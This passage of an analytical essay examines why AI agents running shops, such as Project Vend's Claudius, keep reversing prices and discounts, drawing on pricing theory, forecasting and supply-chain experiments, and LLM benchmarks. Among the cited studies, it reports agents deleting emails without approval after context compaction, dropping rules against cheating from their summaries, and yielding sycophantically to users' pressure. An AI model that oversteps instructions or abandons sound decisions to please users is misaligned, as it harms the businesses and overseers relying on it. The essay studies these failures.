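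Kaji and colleagues also simulated sellers with zero unit cost and a true demand of 1 − p plus noise, so the true slope was −1. After 1,000 periods, the sellers that began by estimating the slope at −1.5 had a median estimate of −1.57, while those that began at −0.5 had a median of −0.66. If sellers with these median estimates had settled, so that their forecasts matched average sales at the price they charged, they would be charging about 0.39 and 0.60 instead of the optimal 0.50. They would lose only 4% or 5% of the possible profit, because the profit curve is flat near its peak.

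The simulated sellers were very impatient, valuing the next period's profit at 60% of the current one's. The theorem does not determine how wrong a more patient seller's final estimate will be. It also assumes that information comes only from the seller's own choices. In a real shop, a change in the wholesale price or a rival's discount can move prices and sales enough for the seller to learn something.

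### Sticking is not flipping

This theory is a problem for the view that ignorance of demand causes thrashing, because incomplete learning leaves a seller charging one wrong price indefinitely. That might describe a can of Coke Zero that stays at $3.00 next to a free one, but not a discount that disappears and comes back.

The companion paper, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto's *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), strengthens the objection. It covers sellers that do not plan ahead, including automated systems and AI agents to which a company has delegated a decision. As long as the price responds smoothly to the seller's beliefs, a small change in belief produces a small change in price, which produces even less new information, so each adjustment is smaller than the last. Such an agent would become steadier over time, even if its price was wrong.

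Thrashing between prices would itself produce the evidence about demand that the agent supposedly lacks. If an agent alternated daily between $2.50 and $3.50 for a month, its sales records would give the slope of the snack machine's demand to within about one sale per dollar, which is enough to put the best price somewhere near $3. If the agent kept alternating after that, the cause would be a failure to use its evidence rather than a lack of evidence.

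The theory does allow for one kind of flipping. In a second example, Harrison and colleagues used two S-shaped demand curves whose best prices are far apart. When the seller's belief in the second curve rises past 54%, its best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. A seller whose belief hovered around 54% would swing between the two prices. But both prices are informative, so its belief soon moves toward certainty and the swings stop. The swings also would not count as thrashing, because a seller with a sound statistical model would make the same changes.

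### An agent that starts again each time

Supporters of the view can reply that these theorems describe a seller that remembers every sale and uses them all in its estimate, so each new day changes the estimate less than the one before. An LLM agent may instead work out its price at each call from only the information in its context, such as yesterday's sales, one invoice and the latest complaint. Its estimate would then keep changing, because the amount of evidence behind it doesn't grow.

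Suppose again that the snack machine's model B is correct and the agent initially gives B a 55% probability, but now it returns to that belief every morning and looks only at yesterday's sales. It charges $4 until a day brings four or fewer sales, then switches to model A and charges $3. The next morning, it sees sales at $3, which fit both models equally well, so it favors B again and returns to $4. It would change its price about 13 times in a 30-day month, compared with at most once if it had a full record.

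The forgetful agent may earn more than one that remembers everything, because an agent that remembers everything can get stuck at $3 and lose $2 every day. The forgetful agent avoids getting stuck and loses $2 on roughly two days in nine. Its reversals are still unwarranted, since a seller that combined the whole month's sales would soon have good evidence for B and stay at $4.

Some pricing algorithms also discard old data. The one in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) includes deliberate price experiments and fits a new demand line to only the most recent batch of sales. It then moves its price part of the way toward the price implied by the new line. A setting controls the step size, and smaller steps make prices more stable. An LLM agent that adopted each new answer in full would lack this damping.

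So the reply is logically sound, and the arithmetic supports it. But the evidence on whether LLM agents really set prices this way is indirect.

The most relevant evidence comes from *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models ran a simulated supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days. The researchers checked whether an agent had looked up every necessary kind of information, such as demand, stock and supplier conditions, before it placed an order or changed a price. GPT-5.5 did so for 97% of these actions and Grok-4.3 for none. Some agents therefore act on incomplete information even when they could look up the rest with a tool call.

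But looking up the facts was not enough for GPT-5.5, which finished with a net worth of about $24,000, while a set of fixed rules with access to hidden information reached $132,000. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble with hidden customer preferences in Bazaar, a simulated auction market where the best agent earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight. Zhang and colleagues also used only each model's best run, and their measures of information gathering do not count price reversals, so an agent that checked nothing could still have left its prices unchanged.

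Other experiments suggest that language models give recent evidence too much weight. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz (2025) found a strong bias toward recent results when models made repeated choices and saw the outcomes. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose batches of experiments in fields such as protein engineering. The models changed their beliefs more in response to new data than a rational learner would. But they kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tried, even though they mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces.

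A seller that overreacts to the latest sales and rarely tries anything new might move back and forth between a few familiar prices. It would then appear both to keep reversing its decisions and to be stuck on the same options. This is an extrapolation from chemistry to selling snacks, however. Akke and colleagues also gave the models their full history of results, so missing records cannot explain the overreaction they found.

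Notes can also pass a fragment from one call to the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a routine task and a choice of two tools, one more reliable than the other. Each model wrote a lesson from a scripted earlier run in which the more reliable tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. Sessions that read the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note, even though all of them could see the log of hundreds of past runs.

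The effect was much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and it was small or undetectable in the Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Choosing a tool is also simpler than setting a price. But a shopkeeper's note that "$3 was too high", written after one slow day, could do the same kind of harm, and a complete sales record might not prevent it.

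A pricing experiment provides evidence against this view. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested whether a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, could find a monopolist's best price without knowing the demand curve. The agent tried different prices and settled within 1% of the best one. In the main experiments, several agents competed, and each received its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, sales and profits, and the pricing plan it had written in the previous round. When two patient agents competed, their prices settled in all ten runs.

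These agents started with no demand model and still became steady, so initial ignorance of demand does not by itself produce endless reversals. Their task was easier than a shopkeeper's, though, because their unit cost was given and never changed, and sales followed exactly from prices with no random variation, so each round showed them the exact demand at the prices charged. A harder test would add Poisson noise to the sales, cut the history from 100 rounds to the last two or three, and count how often the agent reversed its price.

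## The view that the agent misreads noise and delay, as people do

An agent with a reasonable idea of cost and demand could still go wrong by treating random variation in sales as meaningful, or by acting again before its last decision has had time to take effect. People make both mistakes in laboratory experiments, which is one reason to suspect that agents trained on human writing make them too.

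At the snack machine, a price of $3.00 earns an average of $1 a day more than a price of $2.50. But if sales follow a Poisson distribution, the difference in profit between a day at one price and a day at the other has a standard deviation of about $7.40, more than seven times the average difference. If the agent tries each price for a day, $2.50 earns more about 44% of the time and the same about 3% of the time. An agent that breaks ties with a coin toss will therefore rank the two prices wrongly about 45% of the time.

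Suppose the agent runs this two-day test every week and charges the winning price for the other five days. The winner will differ from the previous week's in 49.5% of weeks (2 × 0.45 × 0.55), nearly the same as the 50% expected if the agent chose the price by coin toss.

| Days at each price | Chance of ranking them wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 7 | 36% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 218 | 2% |

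Each price has to run for 218 days before the expected gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. That is 436 days in all, and costs or customers will probably have changed by then.

Bigger pricing mistakes take less time to detect. A price of $4 earns $4 a day less than a price of $3, and 17 days at each price are enough to show the difference. A 25% discount that every customer uses costs the machine $2.25 a day, and detecting that takes about 39 days with the discount and 39 without it. The first phase of Project Vend was shorter than that, so if Claudius's shop had sold as little as the snack machine, its takings could not have shown whether the discount codes were a mistake, and Claudius would have had to work it out from the margins.

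### Reacting too much and too little

In *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011), Mirko Kremer, Brent Moritz and Enno Siemsen studied how people respond to noise by showing them a series of demand figures and asking them to forecast the next one. Two kinds of random shock moved the figures. A temporary shock, such as a rainy day, affected a single period, while a permanent shock, such as a new office opening upstairs, changed the level of demand from then on.

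The best forecast in this setting moves part of the way from the old forecast, F, toward the latest actual demand, D. The new forecast is F + α(D − F), where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. The best weight depends on the size of permanent shocks, c, relative to temporary ones, n, and equals 2/(1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n². With no permanent shocks, the weight is zero and the forecaster should ignore the latest error. If permanent shocks are four times the size of temporary ones, the weight is 0.94, so the forecaster should nearly abandon the old forecast.

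The experiment paid students for accurate forecasts and covered six combinations of c and n. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated the most stable and least stable combinations with 274 students at two universities (*Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*).

| Setting | Best weight | Original study | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (c = 0, n = 10) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
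| Unstable (c = 40, n = 10) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

People overreacted when demand was stable and underreacted when it was not. Kremer and his co-authors call this *system neglect*, because people attend to the latest error and neglect the kind of system that produced it. The subjects adjusted to their setting, but only a third to a half as much as they should have. A seller who always put a weight of about 0.5 on the latest error would make both mistakes.

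In the equation that Katok and colleagues fitted to the stable setting, the Dallas students' forecasts moved toward the latest figure but also returned almost half of the way to a level of about 504 each period. So a typical forecaster chased a random high or low and then came back, which looks a lot like an unwarranted reversal.

The same weight of 0.37 would keep the snack machine's price moving. Suppose the agent knows how strongly customers react to price and is unsure only of the overall level of demand. Its best price then rises by 12.5 cents for each extra daily sale it forecasts. If it sells 5 snacks instead of the expected 8, it lowers its forecast by 1.1 sales and its price by 14 cents. On the next normal day, it raises the price again. Even with constant underlying demand, its price would change direction on about 56% of days. These changes would reduce profit by only about 11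 cents a day, so the agent would have little financial reason to stop making them.

System neglect explains inertia less well. At a weight of 0.79, a forecast reflects 96% of a permanent change within two periods, and even at 0.70 it reflects 91%. An underreaction that small could delay a price change by a few days, but it could not explain why Claudius left the price of its Coke Zero unchanged.

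Still, one shop can face both stable and unstable demand. Sales of an ordinary snack may stay level for months, while an office craze for metal cubes can start and end within a week. An agent that gave the latest sales the same weight for both products would keep changing the snack's price needlessly and would be late to notice that the craze had ended. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* found that the bias does more harm in stable settings than in unstable ones, so the needless price changes may do more harm than the late reaction.

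### Experiments on setting prices

Forecasting is only part of a seller's job, and experiments in which people set prices give a more mixed picture.

In LeBlanc, Civelli and colleagues' *State Dependent Price Setting Rules Under Implicit Thresholds*, subjects earned money by doing a task that stood for production. The best price drifted at random, and the further it moved from the subject's own price, the less each completed task paid. Subjects could reset their price to the best one at any time, but resetting took effort they could have spent producing. So they should have tolerated small gaps and reset only when the gap passed a threshold.

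Most participants seemed to understand that a threshold existed, but they reset too early. They completed fewer production tasks than they should have and earned less as a result. LeBlanc and colleagues suggest that people who are busy producing underestimate how much they lose by interrupting their work. Some resets also seemed to depend on the time since the last one, although only the size of the gap should have mattered.

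This experiment is good evidence that people change prices too often, but not that they misread noise, because the subjects did not have to infer demand from sales and every reset took them to the right price. Their behavior is more like that of an agent that spends time adjusting prices when it should be restocking.

Heymann, Kawamura and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral Heuristics and Market Patterns in a Bertrand-Edgeworth Game*, studied how sellers respond to their own recent results. In the game, several sellers offered the same product, each could supply only a limited amount, and buyers went to the cheapest first. Sellers knew the demand, the costs and everyone's capacity, but saw only their own past prices, sales and profits.

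The subjects were advanced economics students, yet a simple rule described their choices well. They nearly always cut their price after failing to sell out, and raised it or left it alone after selling out. Early on, they raised it almost every time they sold out, but later they held it more often, as if afraid of losing sales. This rule fitted the data better than one based on profit, in which a seller keeps moving its price in the same direction after profit rises and reverses direction after profit falls.

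At the snack machine, either rule would produce frequent reversals. When demand is stable, profit falls from one day to the next about half the time, so a seller following the profit rule would reverse direction about every other day. A seller that raised the price by ten cents after selling 8 or more snacks and cut it by ten cents after selling fewer would also reverse often. At $3, it would raise the price on 55% of days and cut it on the other 45%.

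In Heymann and colleagues' market, though, the rule was reasonable, because unsold capacity was the only sign a seller had that rivals had undercut it. The experiment does not show whether the students would have ignored the same drop in sales if it had been random.

Davis and Korenok (2010), in *Nominal Price Shocks in Monopolistically Competitive Markets*, found the opposite problem. They put 144 students, who earned an average of about $23, into 24 markets of six sellers for 80 periods. Partway through, costs and the whole scale of prices doubled, which raised the predicted price from $12.50 to $25. The sellers saw the change announced on their screens, had calculators that showed their profit at any price, and had already practiced with a similar shock.

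In one group of markets, every seller could change its price in every period at no cost and saw the latest results. In theory, prices should have jumped to the new level at once, but they took far longer. Davis and Korenok attribute this partly to sellers who predicted the average price and set their own near it, instead of working out the most profitable response. Each seller waited for the others, so the whole market moved slowly.

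People therefore change prices too early in one experiment and too late in another. Davis and Korenok's sellers may have been late because they were watching each other, whereas LeBlanc's subjects could reset to the best price without guessing what anyone else would do. An AI shopkeeper that takes its prices from competitors' websites might be slow to change them for the same reason.

None of these three experiments closely resembles the snack machine. A closer match would have a seller with no rivals, an unknown demand curve and randomly varying sales, and would measure how often the seller returned to a price it had just abandoned.

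### Ordering for a single day

Research on ordering has isolated the response to noise better. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock for one day without knowing how many customers will come, and throws away whatever is left. Suppose the snack machine also sells fresh sandwiches, which cost $1 and sell for $4. Each sandwich the seller is short loses $3 of profit, and each unsold one wastes $1. The seller should order the smallest number that meets all demand on at least 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of days. If demand is Poisson with an average of 8, that number is 10. If the sandwiches cost $3, the percentage drops to 25% and the best order is 6.

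*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) found that people order too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one. In the sandwich example, both errors move the order toward the average demand of 8. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with targets of 75% and 25%, and the Management Science Replication Project lists the result as fully replicated.

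This bias, called the pull to the center, makes orders wrong but not unstable. The instability comes from *demand chasing*, or moving the next order toward the latest demand. When people know the distribution of demand and each day's demand is independent, yesterday's demand doesn't help them predict today's, so every such move is a mistake. Schweitzer and Cachon's subjects also chased demand.

Demand chasing can also contribute to the pull to the center, a connection that Rudi and Drake's *Observation bias effects on level and adjustment behavior* traces to earlier work by Bostian and colleagues. If a seller starts each day from the correct order of 10 sandwiches and moves it a third of the way toward yesterday's demand, the average order is 9.3. So an agent whose orders are too low on average may have chosen the right target but kept adjusting away from it. The evidence for chasing is less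 secure, because the replication confirmed only the errors in the average order.

Practice may help. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a paper titled "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions", co-written by Cary Deck, an economist who also worked on the price-resetting experiment. But an LLM agent that reads only the last few days of its history gains little from long experience.

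### Orders already on the way

Delay causes trouble even without noise. Suppose the snack machine sells exactly 8 snacks every day and deliveries take four days. The agent wants 24 snacks left in stock at the end of each day but finds only 16. It should order 16 that day, 8 to replace the day's sales and 8 to close the gap, then go back to ordering 8 a day.

Suppose instead that the agent looks only at the stock in the machine. The next day the machine still has 16 snacks, because the extra ones have not arrived, so the agent orders another 16. It does this for four days. Then the deliveries come in, stock climbs to 48, and the agent orders nothing for six days. That leaves the machine empty a few days later, and the next burst of orders peaks at 32 a day. Each swing is bigger than the one before, although customers have bought 8 snacks every day.

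John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) used a board game called the beer game to study this mistake. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week they receive deliveries, fill as many incoming orders as their stock allows, and order more from the next player up the chain. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the goods take two more to arrive, while the factory waits three weeks for its own production. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1.

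In Sterman's version, customers bought four cases a week and then switched to eight, and nobody warned the players. Orders swung widely, and the swings grew from the retailer to the factory. This is the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders vary more than the demand they are meant to meet, and the variation grows further up the supply chain. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received.

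His players had at least a partial excuse because they didn't know what customers would do next. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that excuse by telling 44 business students, in 11 teams, that customers were equally likely to want any number of cases from zero to eight each week. They left this written on the board throughout. Players earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on how low their team kept its costs over 48 weeks.

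In 82% of comparisons between neighboring players, the one further up the chain still had the more variable orders, and the factory's orders had on average about 5.4 times the variance of the retailer's. The ratio in Sterman's data is about 5.6, so knowing the distribution of demand hardly reduced the amplification.

Croson and Donohue then estimated how each player's orders responded to stock. One extra case should reduce the next order by one, whether it is in the warehouse or on the way. Instead, an extra case in the warehouse reduced the order by 0.24 on average, and one on the way reduced it by 0.03. All 44 players gave goods on the way less weight than goods in the warehouse. So did a group of 20 logistics professionals, although many already knew the game and their swings were somewhat smaller.

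A second group of 44 students could see everyone's stock on screen. Their orders varied less, but 42 of them still neglected stock that was on the way. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, found that seeing everyone's stock significantly reduced the variation in orders among 224 students in Madison but not among 260 in Dallas. Some players' orders varied so much that the average variance in one Dallas group was 8,434, while the median was 20. Croson and Donohue (2022), in *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, point out that some Dallas students played from home and may have been less sure that their teammates understood the game.

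Players may order extra because they distrust their teammates and expect them to panic, rather than because they misread delay. Croson, Donohue and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2012). In their first experiment, customers bought exactly four cases every week. The players knew this, passed a quiz on it and saw it on their screens. The chain began in balance, so if everyone had ordered four cases a week, there would have been no stock or backlog.

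No team kept its orders close to four cases. Even after the researchers excluded two extreme teams, the factories' largest orders averaged 215 cases. The typical player took into account only 8% of the goods already on the way. Some players wrote afterwards that they knew four was the right order but didn't trust the others to place it.

In a later experiment, each person played with three computer partners programmed to follow the best rule, which is to keep stock plus outstanding orders at a fixed total. The researchers told the players this and explained the rule. Swings fell substantially, so uncertainty about other people had caused much of the swinging. But even with the rule in front of them, the typical player counted only 14% of the goods on the way. This result is the most relevant to an AI shopkeeper, because its suppliers usually just fill its orders.

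Ignoring goods already on the way does less harm if the player corrects shortfalls slowly. In the snack example, an agent that made up only a quarter of the apparent shortfall each day would overshoot its target by about three snacks and then settle. Croson and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which slower corrections also made a chain more stable when players ignored outstanding orders.

### From orders to prices

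The findings about orders apply only partly to prices. The pull to the center has no clear equivalent in pricing, because it depends on the different costs of having too much and too little stock. The beer game depends on the delay while goods are in transit, which pricing lacks because a new price applies to the next customer.

However, customers may take time to notice a new price, which makes the same mistake possible. Suppose the machine's regulars need five days to learn that snacks are cheaper. An agent that checks sales every day and cuts the price by ten cents whenever sales are disappointing can take off 50 cents before the first cut has any effect. When sales finally jump, the agent concludes that its price is too low and raises it again. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it on prices.

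The forecasting results carry over best, because both prices and orders depend on a forecast of demand. But a seller that misreads noise should have more erratic orders than prices. When one bad day lowers the snack machine's forecast by 1.1 sales, an agent that orders what it expects to sell cuts its order by 14%, while the best price falls by less than 5%. If an agent's prices swing more than its orders, something else is probably moving the prices, such as customers asking for discounts.

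Mistakes in pricing are also harder to notice than mistakes in ordering. A bad order leaves an empty slot or unsold sandwiches, but a slightly wrong price only lowers average profit a little, which is hard to see in a noisy record. People and agents therefore have less chance to learn that they are changing prices for no reason.

### Language models on the forecasting task

This view applies to LLM agents only if they make the same errors as people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave the stable and unstable forecasting tasks to 11 language models. All 11 showed system neglect, overreacting when demand was stable and underreacting when it was unstable.

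| Forecaster | Weight when stable (best: 0) | Weight when unstable (best: 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Llama's weights are close to those of the students in the original study. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 reacted less to noise than people did, but they were also much slower to adjust to real change. At a weight of 0.33, a forecaster needs six periods to absorb 90% of a permanent shift in demand, and at 0.26 it needs eight. For these two models, the forecasting results point more toward prices that stay the same too long than toward prices that keep reversing.

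The paper concludes that all the models reacted less than people, but this depends on its human figures of 0.59 and 0.89, which are higher than those in the replication report. Compared with the replication report's figures, Qwen reacted more strongly than people in the stable setting. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and none used a reasoning mode. A current model can calculate a standard error in seconds, although an agent running a busy shop may not do so.

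Researchers could test whether an agent running a shop misreads noise by giving it one month of daily sales at $3, shuffling the days, and asking it for a price each time. They would need to repeat the test several times for each order. If demand is stable and the price has not changed, the order of the days carries no information. An agent that chose a lower price whenever the slow days came last would be mistaking noise for a drop in demand.

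## The view that nothing holds the agent to its decisions

On this view, an agent reverses itself because it gives no weight to its earlier decision when the same question comes up again. It could know its costs, estimate demand well and ignore a single slow day, and still bring back a discount it had ended.

Some decisions are more likely to lapse than others. A price of $3 stays on the snack machine's label until the agent changes it, even if the agent forgets it. But the agent has to apply a decision to stop giving discounts every time a customer asks for one, and one lapse is enough to undo it. The lapse can happen because the decision is missing from the text the model receives, or because the model grants the discount even though the text includes the decision.

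### Forgetting

Engineers use the word *compaction* for replacing an agent's overlong history with a summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the agent may then make decisions inconsistent with the original conversation.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave programming agents three rules against cheating at the start of a long task and checked which rules the agents kept when they summarized their work. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

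Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can look at its files to see what it was building, just as a shopkeeping agent can look up its stock and prices. But a ban on discounts is an instruction about what not to do, and it may exist only in the conversation.

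Losing a rule does change an agent's behavior. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterward. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%). When the user restated the instruction after compaction, violations fell to 13 in 100, so forgetting explains much of the problem but not all of it.

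*Governance Decay* (2026) gives clearer evidence of causation. One model broke a rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when the researchers put the rule back into the same summary.

Notes kept outside the context window help only if the agent reads them. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a programming agent four notes relevant to its task, tools for reading them and guidance on using those tools. The agent finished the task in 114 turns without opening any of the notes. This was a single run, and Saha had built a rival system that inserts notes automatically, but a much larger test found similar neglect.

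In Fan, Shen and colleagues' *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran online stores for a simulated year. They received exact notice of when old messages would be deleted and had 20 permanent notes to use as they liked. Reading and writing notes made up only 2.1% of their actions, and 746 of their 2,180 catalog and supplier searches repeated an earlier one in the same run.

Yet these forgetful agents rarely changed their prices. Pricing accounted for 0.66% of their actions, and half of the models averaged fewer than three pricing actions a year. No customer could ask them for a discount, because a fixed formula determined what customers bought. So forgetting can make a policy lapse, but it does not by itself give an agent a reason to change a posted price.

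Other long runs suggest that forgetting is only part of the explanation. Backlund and Petersson found that breakdowns in Vending-Bench typically began when the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managing a simulated fund had a standing instruction to maximize profit, while messages and news urged them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

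### Giving way to the last speaker

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in Project Vend came from training the models to be helpful, which it suggests led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users, supports this. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traced the tendency partly to the human judgments used in training, which rewarded agreement. Training for helpfulness would also help to explain why Seymour Cash, the manager, approved so many lenient requests from Claudius, the shopkeeper, since both ran on the same model.

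The FlipFlop experiment (Laban et al., 2023) tested whether models keep their answers when challenged. A model answered a question, the user replied with something like "Are you sure?", and the model answered again. Models often abandoned correct answers, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Room to Reconsider*.

A seller should sometimes change its mind, however, so it is useful to compare how many right answers it abandons with how many wrong ones it corrects. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a and, when challenged, it abandons right answers at a rate k and corrects wrong ones at a rate c. The challenge changes its accuracy by (1 − a)c − ak. Lee points out that accuracy rises only if a is below c/(c + k), the break-even accuracy. The table uses Lee's results and those in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026).

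| Model and source | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short replies (Lee) | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, long replies (Lee) | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B, long replies (Lee) | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63% |
| Qwen model (*No Usable Linear*) | 41.8% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Llama model (*No Usable Linear*) | 43.1% | 14.0% | 25% |

When Qwen3-4B had room for a long reply, it could work through the question again, and being challenged raised its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. But a shopkeeper that changed its right and wrong answers at the same rates, and started out right nine times in ten, would lose about eight percentage points. The better an agent's decisions are, the more it loses by reconsidering them whenever someone objects.

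A model can concede politely without reversing its decision. OLMo-2 began 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. So when Claudius called a customer's argument excellent, that alone showed little about what it would do next.

These are all small models, but Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 frontier models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. They compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation in which the user had not objected, to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge with no opinion attached. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opinion added 3 points and the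 mild challenge added 15. Neither had an effect on Claude Opus 5. Language models therefore do not inevitably yield to pressure, though a model that resists one kind may give in to another.

The opposing opinion swayed models most where they were already unsure. Its effect was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's 21 repeated answers had been split than on questions where all 21 had agreed. An agent is likely to be split between charging $2.90 and $3.10 for a snack, since both prices earn the same profit. Allowing a 25% discount is a costlier mistake, but an agent that doesn't know its margins may be just as unsure about it. Not knowing its costs could therefore make an agent easier to persuade.

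On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could tell whether a changed answer was an improvement. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. When it replied to that opinion without showing any working, it switched sides 98% of the time. Counting reversals alone would not reveal this difference between the models.

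Yielding to customers explains a shop agent's price cuts better than its price swings, because customers rarely ask to pay more. For a price to go back up, the agent must also be under pressure to raise it, such as from a sales target, a warning about bankruptcy or an employee who criticizes the discounts. Claudius heard from people on both sides. It plausibly yielded twice over its discount codes, first to the argument against them and then to customers who wanted them back.

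### What it means to settle a question

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman developed an account of intentions that describes what such an agent lacks. Unlike a desire, which is weighed against other considerations, an intention settles what to do. Someone who intends to do something stops weighing the alternatives, works out how to do it, and rules out options that conflict with it. They tend not to reconsider, although a good enough reason can still lead them to.

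People need this stability partly because they have limited time to think and partly because their other plans depend on it. An agent's orders likewise depend on the price it sets. At $3, the snack machine needs 8 snacks a day, but at $2.50 it needs 10. If deliveries take four days, an agent that orders for one price and then switches to the other will have the wrong amount of stock.

Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the idea into a design for artificial agents. As Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, the agent keeps its current goals and filters out new options that conflict with them, unless an option looks important enough to override the filter. An LLM agent has no such filter by default, so it weighs its note about choosing $3 like any other consideration.

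### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested the value of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available.

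Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent makes a new plan before every step and arrives after 30, by which time the hole may have disappeared. If planning took no time, both agents would arrive after 10.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because a bold agent would keep heading for a hole that had vanished or pass up a better one nearby. The longer planning took, the more time cautious agents lost by reconsidering.

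Pollack repeated the test in a more complex Tileworld, with 14 levels of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 trials of each combination. More committed agents generally scored higher. The benefit was greatest at moderate rates of change, because agents in a slow world had time to reconsider everything, while committed agents in a very fast one missed too many opportunities. Even so, commitment never became harmful on average within the range she tested. Pollack's agents could abandon a plan for something important enough, which may be why strong commitment did less harm than in the earlier experiment.

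These results apply only partly to a shop. A language model can reconsider a price in seconds, and the price may then stand for days, so the time spent thinking hardly matters. But reconsidering is still risky, because the agent may replace a good decision with a bad one.

Lee's break-even rule gives a rough estimate of when reconsidering becomes worthwhile, depending on how fast conditions change. Suppose the agent starts with the right price, and each day there is a 1% chance that a change in conditions makes it wrong. With Qwen3-4B's rates for long replies, reconsidering is worthwhile only once the chance that the price is still right drops below 76%, which takes 28 days. If the daily chance is 5%, it takes six days. These numbers are not advice for a real shop, because the rates come from quiz questions and the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But they favor reconsidering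 more often when conditions change faster, as in Tileworld, even when thinking takes no time.

### Buyers who can wait

Commitment can also help a seller by changing how customers behave. Someone who wants a hoodie might wait a week to save 75 cents, though someone who wants a snack now will not. In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase analysed the problem that waiting creates for sellers of durable products. Once the keenest buyers have bought, the seller is tempted to cut the price for everyone else. Keen buyers foresee this and wait, so the seller has to charge less from the start. A seller who could make later cuts impossible would remove the reason to wait.

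*Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a laboratory with 282 participants. Each seller faced one buyer for up to ten periods. The product was worth about 250 to a keen buyer and 125 to a less keen one, and it lost value quickly. The seller knew only that the buyer had a 60% chance of being keen.

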